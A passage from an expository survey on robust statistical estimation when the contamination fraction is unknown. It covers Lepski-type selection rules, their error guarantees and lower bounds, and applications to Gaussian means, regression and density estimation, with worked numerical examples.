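2. Run the algorithm on the same data at each level β to get an estimate x_β.
3. For each level β, check whether x_β lies within f(β) + f(β′) of the estimate at every higher level β′.
4. Report the estimate at the lowest level that passes.

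The tolerance is f(β) + f(β′) because two estimates can be at most that far apart if each is within its bound of the same true value. A larger gap means that at least one of the bounds has failed. The highest level always passes because there is no higher level to compare it with.

The idea goes back to Oleg Lepski's work around 1990 on a different problem. *A Probabilistic Oracle Inequality and Quantification of Uncertainty* (2022) describes this problem, in which an analyst wants to recover a signal from noisy measurements of its components and must decide how many to keep. Keeping too few loses an unknown amount of the signal, while keeping m adds noise of a known size proportional to √m. Lepski's rule chooses the smallest number whose estimate differs from every estimate with more components by at most a multiple of the latter's noise. In robust estimation, the assumed contamination level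 replaces the number of components. Liu and Gao use a reversed version of the rule for density estimation when the smoothness is known but the contamination level ε is not.

### A worked example

Take an invented case in which the true value is 0, the true fraction is ε = 0.1 and the error bound is f(β) = 2β. The algorithm returns these estimates:

| Assumed level β | Bound f(β) | Estimate | Agrees with all higher levels? |
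|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Nothing to compare |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.9 | No |
| 0.025 | 0.05 | 1.5 | No |

The estimates at levels 0.05 and 0.1 differ by 0.8, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The estimates at 0.025 and 0.05 differ by 0.6, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.15, so both lower levels fail. The estimate at 0.1 differs from those at the two higher levels by 0.05 and 0.2, within the tolerances of 0.6 and 1.0. The rule therefore selects level 0.1 and returns its estimate, which is also 0.1.

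If the estimate at level 0.05 is 0.25 instead of 0.9, its distances from the estimates at the three higher levels are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. These are within the tolerances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, so level 0.05 passes. Level 0.025 still fails, so the rule selects 0.05 and reports 0.25. This level is too low and the estimate is worse than before, but its error is still below the rule's maximum of 3f(0.1) = 0.6.

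### Why the error is at most three times the bound

Suppose ε is one of the grid levels and the bounds hold at ε and every higher level. Let θ be the true value and |x − y| the distance between x and y. The argument uses the triangle inequality twice.

First, level ε passes the check. For every higher level β,

|x_β − x_ε| ≤ |x_β − θ| + |θ − x_ε| ≤ f(β) + f(ε).

The selected level, call it s, is the lowest that passes, so it is either ε or something lower. Second, if s is lower than ε, it has passed its own comparison with ε. Since f is increasing, this gives

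|x_s − θ| ≤ |x_s − x_ε| + |x_ε − θ| ≤ f(s) + f(ε) + f(ε) ≤ 3f(ε).

If s equals ε, the error is at most f(ε). The proof does not require the algorithm to work at level s. An estimate from a level that is too low can be selected, but only if it is close to the good estimate at ε. The estimates can be numbers, vectors or distributions, as long as the distance between them obeys the triangle inequality.

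The proof also allows an analyst to work down from the highest level and stop at the first failure. Every level from ε upwards passes, so the last level to pass is ε or lower, and the guarantee is the same. In the first version of the example, this makes the run at level 0.025 unnecessary.

### A factor of two from intersecting balls

Jain and colleagues reduce the factor from 3 to 2 by reporting a new point instead of one of the estimates. They draw a ball of radius f(β) around each x_β, find the lowest level for which the balls at that level and all higher levels have a point in common, and report any such point.

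Every ball at level ε or higher contains θ, so the selected level is again at most ε. The reported point therefore lies in the ball of radius f(ε) around x_ε, as θ does, so the two points are at most 2f(ε) apart.

In the example, the balls are intervals. Those for the three highest levels share the range from −0.1 to 0.3, which the interval for level 0.05, from 0.8 to 1.0, does not overlap. The analyst can report any number in the shared range with an error of at most 0.3, within the guarantee of 0.4. In the altered version, the interval for 0.05 runs from 0.15 to 0.35, so the shared range becomes 0.15 to 0.3.

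Finding a common point is easy on a line but can be hard in more complicated spaces, whereas the pairwise rule needs only distances. The ball method can also reject a level at which every pair of estimates agrees. For example, three discs in a plane can overlap in pairs without sharing a point.

No rule that sees only the estimates and their bounds can guarantee a factor below 2. Jain and colleagues prove this with two levels. Let the bound be 1 at the higher level and 0.01 at the lower, and let the estimates be 0 and 1.01. Two situations fit:

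- The lower level is high enough, and the true value is 1. To achieve a factor c, the rule must report something within 0.01c of 1.
- Only the higher level is high enough, and the true value is −1. The rule must then report something within c of −1.

The rule gets the same input both times, so a single answer must satisfy both requirements. The two true values are 2 apart, so 1.01c must be at least 2, which means c is at least 1.98. Reducing the lower bound further brings this minimum value of c as close to 2 as one likes.

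The argument treats the estimates as arbitrary points and ignores the sample they came from, so the factor of 2 does not limit methods that use the raw data. Such a method may be able to tell the two situations apart, or may not need to choose between levels. The median, for example, never compares levels. *Robust and efficient mean estimation* (2020) divides the data into blocks, and the best number of blocks depends on how many outliers there are. It chooses this number using the standard deviations within the blocks, without comparing the resulting estimates. It aims for a number of blocks at which the harmonic mean of those standard deviations is close to the standard deviation of clean data. The analyst can compute the harmonic mean for any number of blocks.

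### Grid spacing and the number of runs

The true fraction ε rarely falls on the grid. When it doesn't, the proof applies to the next grid level above ε, which is at most the grid ratio times ε. If f(β) = 2β, the guarantee weakens from 3f(ε) to at most 6f(ε) with a ratio of 2, or to at most 3.3f(ε) with a ratio of 1.1.

A finer grid takes more runs. Going from 0.4 down to 0.001 takes 10 runs with a ratio of 2 and 64 with a ratio of 1.1. The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the range, so extending the grid down to 0.0001 at a ratio of 2 adds three or four. In most problems f includes sampling noise, which doesn't shrink with β, so the grid can stop once contamination adds less than the noise, because lower levels bring little benefit.

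The error bounds usually hold only with high probability, and the proof needs them to hold simultaneously at every level from ε upwards. If each bound fails with probability 1%, the chance that at least one of ten fails can be as high as 10%. The analyst therefore has to set a smaller failure probability for each bound. This usually increases f only slightly, because f tends to depend logarithmically on the failure probability.

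### The Gaussian mean in many dimensions

Dalalyan and Minasyan (2020), in *All-in-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean*, show which properties of an estimator are kept and which are lost when ε is selected from the data instead of known in advance. They estimate the mean of p-dimensional normal data with a known covariance matrix when an adversary can replace some of the observations.

Removing outliers one at a time doesn't work well here. With 100 independent coordinates of variance 1, a clean observation is typically about 10 away from the centre. If 10% of the data sit together at a distance of 10, none of them looks unusual, yet they shift the mean by 1. They do inflate the variance along one direction, and the algorithm uses this:

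1. Start at the spatial median.
2. Give each observation a weight of at most 1/((1−β)n), chosen so that the largest variance around the current estimate exceeds the clean variance by as little as possible.
3. Move to the weighted mean, and repeat steps 2 and 3 a number of times that grows only with the logarithm of the dimension.

As in projected gradient descent, the assumed level β limits how much data the algorithm can ignore. When the analyst knows ε, the estimator has five properties, and selection preserves four of them:

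| Property | With ε known | With selection |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Polynomial in the dimension and sample size | The same for each of a few runs, plus a check for overlapping balls |
| Response to shifting, rotating or uniformly rescaling the data | The estimate changes in the same way | Unchanged |
| Tolerance of contamination | Near-optimal rate up to about 27.6% | Slightly lower limit |
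| Worst-case error, for variance 1 | Order √(p/n) + ε√log(1/ε) | Same order, with a bound three times as large |
| Asymptotic efficiency | Yes, if ε shrinks fast enough | Lost |

The best possible rate is √(p/n) + ε, so the estimator's rate is worse only by a factor of √log(1/ε). Lower bounds for a broad class of fast algorithms include the same factor.

Dalalyan and Minasyan credit a 2019 paper by Collier and Dalalyan with using the procedure in robust estimation before them. They check whether the balls intersect but report the estimate at the selected level. That estimate may lie outside the intersection, which is why their factor is 3 rather than 2. Their grid starts just below 27.6% and goes down to roughly 0.28√(p/n). For 10,000 observations in 100 dimensions, the lower end is 2.8%, and a grid ratio of 1.11 requires about 22 runs.

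Asymptotic efficiency means that, as the sample grows and contamination becomes negligible, the error approaches that of the ordinary mean on clean data. A guarantee with a constant factor of 3 can't establish this, since even a factor of 1.1 would be too large. The guarantee is only an upper bound, so the selected estimate need not be three times worse in practice. The efficiency result for a known level doesn't apply either, because it requires β²log(1/β) to be negligible compared with p/n, and even the lowest level on the grid is too high for that. Dalalyan and Minasyan's simulations use the version that is given ε, so they don't show how much accuracy selection loses on typical data.

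### Mean-shift contamination

Under mean-shift contamination, bad observations have arbitrary centres but the same normal noise as good ones. An estimator can then do better than the median, but the best methods have a setting that depends on ε. Kotekal and Gao (2024), in *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference*, prove that in one dimension the error can shrink to zero as the sample grows even if ε stays fixed, provided the clean observations outnumber the contaminated ones by much more than √n. In Huber's model, the error cannot shrink to zero when ε is fixed.

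For a candidate centre μ and a frequency ω, their estimator averages cos(ω(X−μ)) and sin(ω(X−μ)) over the observations and multiplies both averages by e^(ω²/2) to cancel the effect of the normal noise. At the true centre, ignoring sampling noise, the clean observations contribute 1−ε to the first average and 0 to the second at every frequency. The contaminants can move the pair of averages by at most ε from the point (1−ε, 0). The estimator chooses the μ that best fits this pattern over a range of frequencies. Higher frequencies locate the centre more precisely, but the factor e^(ω²/2) also magnifies sampling noise, so the useful range of frequencies widens only slowly with n.

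The resulting rate reflects this. Once ε is above 1/√n, the smallest possible worst-case error is of order

ε / √log(1 + nε²(1−2ε)²).

At ε = 0.10, ignoring constants, this is 0.049 for 10,000 observations and 0.034 for a million. Both the pattern the estimator fits and the range of frequencies depend on the number of contaminated observations. When that number is unknown, Kotekal and Gao use Lepski's method. They note that the median makes this step unnecessary in Huber's model.

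*Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2025) gives the first fast algorithm for many dimensions. To reach an error of η in d dimensions, it needs roughly d/η² + 2^(C/η²) observations for some constant C, which is close to the minimum. The algorithm starts from a rough estimate and computes a matrix of second moments in which distant observations count for little. Directions in which this matrix is small can contain almost none of the remaining error, so the algorithm discards them. It repeats this until about 1/η² dimensions are left, then searches those exhaustively. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (2026) addresses how many observations are necessary when the noise has other shapes, such as a uniform distribution.

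The main algorithm does not need the exact value of ε for contamination of up to 49%, but its guarantee gets worse very quickly as ε approaches one half. Diakonikolas and colleagues measure closeness to one half by γ = 1/(1−2ε) and obtain an error of e^(Cγ²)·η when the algorithm is given γ, where C is again an unspecified constant. Always assuming a fraction near one half would be valid but would give an enormous bound even for fairly clean data. They therefore apply Lepski-type selection to γ, doubling it at each grid level. Each doubling halves the distance between the assumed fraction and one half, as in the sequence 0.10, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45. The selected estimate has an error of at most 3e^(4Cγ²)·η, which is still a constant times η for any fixed ε below one half.

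That constant may be large, however. If C were 1, the factor at ε = 0.10 would be 4.8 with γ known and about 1,550 after selection. Almost all of the increase comes from the coarse grid, because f rises steeply here. With a grid ratio of 1.1 instead of 2, the factor would be about 20. This difference matters to an analyst using the method, even though it does not affect the rate.

### The selected level is not an estimate of ε

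In the altered worked example, the rule selected 0.05 although the true fraction was 0.10, and it can select a much lower level than that. In the earlier one-sided case, 90% of a very large sample comes from N(0,1) and the other 10% all equal 2. Suppose the algorithm is the trimmed mean, which at assumed level β removes a share β of the sample from each end. Its worst-case bias, which serves as f(β), is 0 at β = 0, 0.11 at β = 0.05, 0.21 at β = 0.10 and 0.55 at β = 0.25. The estimates are 0.200 without trimming, 0.204 with 10% trimmed from each end and 0.154 with 25% trimmed from each end. They differ by much less than the tolerances, so the rule selects level 0 and reports the mean.

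Comparing variances led to the same choice, but the selection rule drops the mean even later as the contaminants move outwards. It does so only when they are about 4.3 from the centre, whereas the mean's variance exceeds the median's once they are 3.46 away. The rule does, however, limit the error for every Q. Here the error of 0.20 is even below f(0.10), the bound for an analyst who knows ε.

The selected level gives only a lower bound on ε, as always in Huber's model. If the bounds hold, the selected level is at most the first grid level at or above ε, so ε must exceed the grid level just below the selected one. In the original worked example, selecting 0.1 shows that ε is above 0.05.

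Lepski's method can also overestimate the contamination level, as shown by an experiment in topological data analysis, which looks for features such as loops and holes in clouds of points. Vishwanath, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Topological Inference in the Presence of Outliers*, divide the data into blocks and take a median across them. The number of blocks must be more than twice the number of outliers, and they use Lepski's method to choose it. In 30 samples with 500 points on a circle and between 50 and 150 outliers, the selected number of outliers was consistently at least the true number. Rounding up to the grid explains a small excess, but a larger one would mean that the bounds in use were too small.

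The bound at the selected level also fails to give a valid confidence interval. In the altered example, the interval 0.25 ± f(0.05) runs from 0.15 to 0.35 and excludes the true value of 0. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* notes that selecting an accurate estimate is a different task from measuring its error.

### The bound has to be known, including its constants

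Knowing the rate at which the error grows with β is not enough to apply the rule, because the tolerances are actual distances. In the first worked example, the correct bound was f(β) = 2β. With the same five estimates but other constants, the rule gives:

| Bound used | Selected level | Reported estimate | Guarantee 3f(0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2β | 0.4 | 0.3 | None, because the bound is false |
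| 2β | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 6β | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 12β | 0.025 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

If the error bound is too small, the rule rejects good estimates and selects a high contamination level. If the bound is three times too large, it is still valid and the theorem still holds, but the rule accepts an estimate nine times worse than the one it should have chosen.

Theoretical bounds are often much looser than that. The constant in Dalalyan and Minasyan's selection rule has no stated value, so nobody can run the rule as written. They give an explicit constant for a related bound on the root mean squared error. For 10,000 observations in 100 dimensions, this bound is about 5.0 at an assumed level of 10% and about 2.0 at their lowest level of 2.8%. Suppose an analyst uses these values as f, and 10% of the data are outliers at a single point 20 away from the centre. At the 10% level, the algorithm can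 give the outliers zero weight, and its error is about 0.1. At 2.8%, it must give them at least 7.4% of the total weight, which shifts the estimate by about 1.5. The two estimates differ by roughly 1.5 and the tolerance is 7, so the rule selects the lowest level, where the error is about fifteen times larger than at 10%.

Other users of Lepski's method report the same weakness. *Adaptive Huber Regression* (2017), which uses it to adapt to an unknown noise variance, warns that the method's effectiveness depends on how sharp the constants in the theoretical bounds are. Lepski's original rule also contains a constant, which *A Probabilistic Oracle Inequality and Quantification of Uncertainty* calls a "fudge parameter". *Applying Lepskij-Balancing in Practice* (2010), which deals with reconstructing signals from indirect measurements, treats knowledge of the noise behaviour as the key to the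 method. In that setting, an analyst can often measure the noise in advance. The corresponding quantity in robust statistics is the worst error that any contaminating distribution could cause, and an analyst cannot measure that by calibration.

The range of the grid can also matter. In the topological application, the error bound at every level includes the highest number of outliers under consideration. Vishwanath and colleagues show that if the analyst sets this limit much too high, the accuracy they can guarantee depends on the limit rather than the true number of outliers. They suggest first finding a reasonable range by shuffling the data repeatedly and looking for the number of blocks at which the results vary least. In their experiment, this tended to underestimate the number of outliers, so they widen the range before applying Lepski's method.

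Sometimes the error bound f depends on another unknown quantity that the analyst can estimate well enough. Jain and colleagues give the example of a random network in which any two nodes are linked with the same probability, and somebody has tampered with all the links of some nodes. The error bound for the link probability depends on that probability. They run the algorithm once at the highest assumed contamination level to get a rough but valid estimate, then use it to calculate f for all the other levels. The extra error is negligible except in very sparse or very dense networks with almost no contamination. But this approach needs a valid rough estimate to start from. Jain and colleagues show that when ε is unknown and the spread of the clean data is completely unknown, no method can match the guarantee available to someone who knows either one.

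## When the scale or smoothness is unknown as well

Lepski-type selection works when the contamination fraction ε is the only unknown, but often the analyst doesn't know the clean data's standard deviation or the smoothness of its density either. A second unknown is sometimes harmless, but in some problems it prevents every method from matching one that is given either quantity. It can remove both things that selection relies on: an ordering in which every candidate from the right one upwards is trustworthy, and an error bound that the analyst can compute for each candidate.

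### Two settings without an order

Jain and colleagues show how the ordering breaks down with a small puzzle. An algorithm has two settings, each of which can be low or high. Its estimate is within a known bound of the true value as long as neither setting is too low. Suppose it returns the following:

| First setting | Second setting | Bound | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 1 | 0 |
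| Low | High | 0 | 1 |
| High | Low | 0 | −1 |

The true value is 1 if only the second setting has to be high, and −1 if only the first does. Both values are within 1 of the estimate in the top row, so that row can't be used to tell them apart. Someone who knew which setting mattered would make no error, but no single answer can be correct in both cases.

With one setting, the higher of two levels is valid whenever the lower one is. Here, neither of the last two rows is at least as high as the other in both settings, so one can be valid while the other is far off.

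### Unknown fraction and unknown standard deviation

In the puzzle, the only input is the estimates, so a method that uses the raw data might still succeed. Jain and colleagues therefore give an estimation problem in which no method can succeed, even with the raw data.

If the analyst assumes only that the clean data have a finite standard deviation σ, the best achievable error in estimating their mean is of order σ√ε, apart from sampling noise. This is worse than the order ε for normal data, because a small share of the clean values may lie far from the rest and still count towards the mean.

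Knowing either ε or σ is enough to achieve this error. If ε is known, the analyst can trim a fraction ε of the observations from each end and average the rest. If σ is known, the analyst can repeatedly remove the observation farthest from the current mean, until the mean squared deviation of the remaining observations is of order σ².

Now suppose that 90% of a very large sample equals 0 and 10% equals 10. There are two explanations:

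- Every clean value is 0, and the tens are contamination. The true mean is 0, σ is 0 and ε is 0.10.
- All the data are clean. The true mean is 1, σ is 3 and ε is 0.

The target error σ√ε is zero in both cases, because σ is zero in the first and ε is zero in the second. A method that achieved the target would have to return 0 in one case and 1 in the other, from identical data. Any estimate is therefore off by at least 0.5 in one of the cases, and this rises to at least 50 if the distant value is 1,000 instead of 10. Allowing a fixed extra error e doesn't help either. Jain and colleagues put the distant point at 21e, which makes the two means 2.1e apart, so any estimate is off by more than e in one of the cases.

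Knowing either ε or σ is enough to decide whether to remove the tens. An analyst who knows that ε is 0.10 removes them and reports 0, but if they know that ε is 0, they remove nothing and report 1. If they know instead that σ is 0, they remove every ten. If they know that σ is 3, they remove nothing, because the mean squared deviation is 9, which equals σ².

The analyst can still protect against a stated maximum contamination level without knowing σ. Trimming 10% from each end guarantees an error of order σ√0.10 for any ε up to 10%. In the example, the trimmed mean is 0, which is off by 1, or σ/3, in the second case. But the analyst can't get a smaller error when the data are cleaner.

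Jain and colleagues dealt with a second unknown in the random-network example by estimating it roughly at the highest contamination level. This approach doesn't work here because σ is 0 under one explanation and 3 under the other, and no estimate is within a constant factor of both.

An unknown σ causes no such trouble if the analyst has a good upper bound on ε. The block method of *Robust and efficient mean estimation* weights each block's mean by the inverse of the within-block standard deviation, or by a power of that inverse. Only the relative weights matter, so the overall scale of the data cancels out. The analyst still needs the bound on ε to choose the number of blocks.

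The same paper's guarantees hold uniformly only for distributions that satisfy a mild extra condition, such as a limit on a higher moment relative to the variance. Such a condition also weakens the counterexample. The kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by σ⁴, is 3 for normal data and 8.1 for the data with 10% at a distant point. If the analyst can assume that the clean data have a kurtosis of at most 5, a clean two-point distribution must have at least about 15% of its values at each point, so 10% contamination can no longer imitate it.

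### How a known shape fixes the scale

The shape of normal data is known, so the middle of the sample determines the scale. The interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the data, is 1.349σ for clean normal data. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) gives it as a simple robust estimate of the variance. According to the same paper, not knowing ε usually matters little, but one exception is when the covariance matrix is also unknown.

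Contamination has a limited effect on the interquartile range. At ε = 0.10, in a large sample, the interquartile range lies between 1.179σ, when all the contaminants are near the centre, and 1.557σ, when they are all far out on one side. An analyst who allows for up to 10% contamination can therefore divide the observed interquartile range by 1.179 to get an estimate between σ and 1.32σ. Using this estimate in place of σ increases error bounds proportional to σ by at most the same factor, and the analyst can use these bounds to select ε in the usual way.

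The two-point example has no counterpart here, because a normal distribution can't have 10% of its values at a distant point unless its middle half is also more spread out.

Under mean-shift contamination, Kotekal and Gao likewise estimate an unknown variance before the mean. Diakonikolas and colleagues add that the theory still applies if the bad observations are noisier than the good ones, because the extra noise can count as part of the bad observations' arbitrary centres. If the bad observations are less noisy, the problem becomes as hard as under Huber's model, and the error no longer shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

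### Selecting the noise scale in regression

The clipping point of Huber's estimator is a multiple of the noise scale, which the analyst rarely knows in regression. *Scale calibration for high-dimensional robust regression* (Loh, 2018) uses Lepski's method to choose the clipping point in a regression with n observations and p predictors, of which only k matter. The estimator combines Huber's clipping with a penalty on large coefficients. The standard deviation of the noise is σ.

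If the clipping point τ is at least 3σ, the error in the coefficients is, with high probability, at most

Cτ √(k log p / n),

for a constant C. This is the kind of guarantee that selection needs. The bound increases with the setting, it contains no other unknown if the analyst has a value for k, and it holds for every setting above a threshold. Loh applies the selection rule to a grid of scales s that double from a lower limit to an upper limit for σ, and fits the regression with τ = 3s each time. The tolerance for comparing an estimate with the one at a larger scale s is 6Cs √(k log p / n).

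The resulting error is at most 18Cσ √(k log p / n), six times the bound for a known σ. A factor of 3 comes from the selection and a factor of 2 from the grid.

The data can supply the upper limit. The variance of the response is the variance of the true regression line plus that of the noise, so it can't be smaller than the noise variance. Loh estimates it by averaging the squared responses within blocks, taking the median of these averages and doubling it. The lower limit is the upper limit divided by a power of two. Extending the grid downwards by a factor of about 1,000 requires only ten more fits.

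This makes the noise scale easier to handle than the contamination fraction, for which the sample provides no upper bound. But σ here is the standard deviation of all the noise, including any contaminants. If 95% of the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and 5% have one of 100, σ is about 22. Loh's guarantee is then proportional to 22, and the usual theory for unclipped regression gives one proportional to 100, while an analyst would hope for 1. Loh's guarantee approaches the clean scale only if the contaminants add little to the total variance.

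The method also assumes that the noise is symmetric and independent of the predictors, so clipping causes no bias and a poor choice of scale only increases the variance of the estimate. Older rules for choosing the clipping point rely on the same symmetry, but they minimise an estimated variance, whereas Loh's rule compares the estimates with one another. Loh's rule guarantees a small error, but it is not guaranteed to find the best scale.

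*Adaptive Huber Regression* drops the symmetry assumption. The noise needs only a mean of zero and, in the version with selection, a finite variance. Clipping asymmetric noise causes bias of order σ²/τ, so the clipping point τ has to grow with the sample size n. The paper sets τ = σ√(n/t), where a larger t makes the guarantee more likely to hold. Selection over σ multiplies the error bound by three times the grid ratio, or 4.5 at the suggested ratio of 1.5. The paper suggests setting the grid limits by dividing and multiplying the residual standard deviation from least squares by some constant. Its simulations use a simpler method, scaling τ by a rough estimate of σ and choosing the remaining factor from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 by cross-validation.

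This protects against heavy tails rather than contamination in Huber's sense, as the paper points out. With 10,000 observations and the suggested t = log n, the clipping point is 33σ. Suppose the clean noise has standard deviation 1 and 5% of the responses are 30 too high. Clipping at 33 then leaves them all untouched, and they raise the fitted line by about 1.5.

### Estimating a density at one point

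Liu and Gao give the fullest account of how much a second unknown reduces accuracy. The data come from (1−ε)f + εg, where f is the clean density and g is the contamination density, and the analyst wants to estimate f at a single point, say 0.

The second unknown is the smoothness of f, written β₀ (unrelated to the assumed level β). For β₀ up to 1, smoothness β₀ means that f(x) and f(y) differ by at most L|x−y|^β₀ for any two points x and y and some constant L. For β₀ between 1 and 2, the slope of f satisfies the same condition with exponent β₀−1, and so on for higher derivatives. A larger β₀ means a smoother density.

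The simplest estimator takes a window of width h around 0 and divides the share of observations in it by h. (For β₀ above 2 the observations need weights, some of them negative.) If the contamination can have any distribution, the squared error is of the order of the largest of three terms:

- **1/(nh)** is the variance. About nh observations fall in the window, and a wider window reduces the scatter.
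- **h^(2β₀)** is the squared smoothing error, which arises because f is not constant across the window.
- **ε²/h²** is the squared effect of contamination. If all the contaminants sit at 0, they add ε to the share in the window and therefore ε/h to the estimate.

These are the sizes of the three errors, before squaring, when f is the standard normal density, whose height at 0 is 0.399, and there are 10,000 observations with up to 1% contamination:

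| Window width h | Standard deviation | Smoothing error | Largest shift from contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.020 | under 0.001 | 0.096 |
| 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.058 | 0.003 |

An analyst who knows both ε and β₀ can balance the terms by taking h to be the larger of n^(−1/(2β₀+1)) and ε^(1/(β₀+1)). The squared error is then of order

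n^(−2β₀/(2β₀+1)) ∨ ε^(2β₀/(β₀+1)),

where ∨ means the larger of the two. Liu and Gao prove that this is the minimax rate. The first part is the usual rate for clean data. The second depends on the smoothness because a smoother density permits a wider window, which dilutes the contaminants. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the unsquared error from contamination is 0.10 for β₀ = 1 and 0.046 for β₀ = 2. With β₀ = 2 and 10,000 observations, contamination starts to affect the rate at about 40 bad values.

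Estimating the whole density is less sensitive to contamination than estimating it at one point, because a spike of contamination can badly distort the estimate at that point but covers only a small part of the interval. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* shows that contamination adds only ε² to the squared error of the whole-density estimate, whatever the smoothness, and that about 250 bad values are tolerable in the same example. *Robust density estimation over star-shaped density classes* (2025) notes that Zhang and Ren (2023) studied adaptation for errors measured over the whole space.

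### One unknown needs one known curve

To choose the window width h from the data, the analyst needs what Liu and Gao call a reference curve, which bounds the error on one side of the best h and contains no unknown quantities. Two of the three terms fall as h grows and one rises, so there are two possible curves.

If ε is known but β₀ is not, the analyst can still compute the part of the error bound that falls as h grows, 1/(nh) + ε²/h². The rule picks the largest h whose estimate differs from the estimate at every smaller width l by at most a constant times √(log n/(nl)) + ε/l. As long as the estimates agree this closely, the smoothing error is no larger than the errors from sampling and contamination.

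If β₀ is known but ε is not, the analyst can compute the rising part, h^(2β₀). The rule then works in reverse, picking the smallest h whose estimate differs from the estimate at every larger width l by at most a constant times l^β₀.

Both rules achieve the minimax rate, except that n/log n replaces n in the first part. Liu and Gao note that no adaptive method can avoid this logarithmic factor. The factor isn't negligible in practice, since for β₀ = 2 and 10,000 observations it multiplies the sampling part of the squared error by about 6.

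If ε and β₀ are both unknown, the analyst can't compute the falling curve, which depends on ε, or the rising curve, which depends on β₀. When two windows give different estimates, contaminants may have inflated the estimate from the narrow window, or smoothing may have flattened the estimate from the wide one.

No other method can solve the problem either. Suppose that a very large sample has the density

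0.99 · N(0,1) + 0.01 · N(0, 0.05²),

a normal curve with a narrow bump on top. If f is smooth, the bump is 1% contamination and f(0) is 0.399. If the data are clean, the bump belongs to f, which is then a rougher density with f(0) = 0.475. Knowing the smoothness would rule out the second explanation, and knowing that ε = 0 would rule out the first. With neither, any estimate is off by at least 0.038 in one of the two cases.

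Liu and Gao generalize this. They give the bump a weight of ε and a width proportional to ε^(1/(β′+1)), so the mixture has smoothness β′ and the two possible values of f(0) differ by order ε^(β′/(β′+1)). Suppose a method guaranteed a squared error of order n^(−r₁(β₀)) ∨ ε^(r₂(β₀)) for some positive functions r₁ and r₂. If the data are clean, its error would have to vanish as n grows. If they are contaminated and f has smoothness β₀, its squared error in large samples would have to be at most of order ε^(r₂(β₀)). But one of the two squared errors is at least of order ε^(2β′/(β′+1)), and this exponent is smaller than r₂(β₀) when β′ is close to zero. The guarantee therefore fails for small ε, however slow the guaranteed rate.

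An analyst who knows only a lower bound on the smoothness can still estimate f(0) consistently. If the reverse rule uses this bound, the error goes to zero as n grows and ε shrinks, but at the rate for the bound rather than for the true smoothness. For example, an analyst who knows only that β₀ is at least 1 gets the guarantee of 0.10 at ε = 0.01, even if β₀ is really 2.

### Smooth contamination

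A restriction on the contamination removes the impossibility. Suppose that g is also a density, with smoothness β₁, and that its height at 0 is at most m. A narrow spike is then impossible, and the minimax rate for the squared error becomes

n^(−2β₀/(2β₀+1)) ∨ ε²(1∧m)² ∨ n^(−2β₁/(2β₁+1)) ε^(2/(2β₁+1)),

where 1∧m is the smaller of 1 and m. The second term is the effect of contaminants at 0 itself. The third comes from contaminants near 0, which enter the window even if g(0) is zero.

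Achieving this rate requires knowing ε. If g(0) = 0, the density of the data at 0 is (1−ε)f(0), and the analyst has to divide by 1−ε to recover f(0). Without knowing ε, the analyst can't make this correction, and the error is of order ε even though there are no contaminants at 0. When ε is unknown, ε² therefore replaces ε²(1∧m)² in the rate. The third term drops out because it never exceeds the larger of ε² and the first term.

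Liu and Gao prove that this loss is unavoidable with two descriptions of the same data. Let f₀ be a normal density, and let g have two humps on either side of 0 and a height of zero at 0 itself. For any ε̃ smaller than ε,

(1−ε) f₀ + ε g = (1−ε̃) f̃ + ε̃ g, where f̃ = [(1−ε) f₀ + (ε−ε̃) g] / (1−ε̃).

The second description moves part of the contamination into the clean density. At 0 the two clean densities differ by f₀(0)(ε−ε̃)/(1−ε̃). With ε = 0.10, ε̃ = 0.01 and a standard normal f₀, their values there are 0.399 and 0.363. A method whose error is of order ε̃ when the contamination fraction is ε̃ must therefore have an error of order ε when the fraction is ε, if ε is much larger than ε̃.

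Adaptation is still possible when both ε and the smoothness are unknown. The part of the contamination error that depends on the window width h is now ε²h^(2β₁), which increases with h, as the smoothing error does. Only the term 1/(nh) decreases with h, and it contains no unknown quantities. An ordinary Lepski rule that uses 1/(nh) as its reference curve therefore adapts to both ε and the smoothness at once.

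To compare the two kinds of contamination, write A(n) for n^(−2β₀/(2β₀+1)), B(n) for n^(−2β₁/(2β₁+1)) ε^(2/(2β₁+1)), and N for n/log n. The best possible rates for the squared error are:

| Unknown | Arbitrary contamination | Smooth contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A(n) ∨ ε^(2β₀/(β₀+1)) | A(n) ∨ ε²(1∧m)² ∨ B(n) |
| ε | A(N) ∨ ε^(2β₀/(β₀+1)) | A(n) ∨ ε² |
| Smoothness | A(N) ∨ ε^(2β₀/(β₀+1)) | A(N) ∨ ε²(1∧m)² ∨ B(N) |
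| Both | No rate of this form | A(N) ∨ ε² |

The gap between the two columns widens when each observation is a vector of d measurements. Arbitrary contamination then contributes ε^(2β₀/(β₀+d)) to the squared error, while smooth contamination with m of at least 1 still contributes ε². With β₀ = 2 and 10,000 observations, again ignoring constants, arbitrary contamination begins to affect the rate at about 0.4% in one dimension, and smooth contamination at about 2.5%. In ten dimensions, the thresholds are about 0.04% (four contaminated observations) and 27%.

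## Confidence intervals for Gaussian data when the fraction is unknown

For normal data with a known variance, an analyst who doesn't know the contamination fraction ε can still compute a valid confidence interval for the centre θ that gets shorter as the sample grows. But the interval shrinks extremely slowly, even if the data are uncontaminated. Luo and Gao proved this in a 2024 preprint, since published in The Annals of Statistics (2026). Constructing such an interval had been a recognised open problem.

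### Why a good estimate doesn't supply an interval

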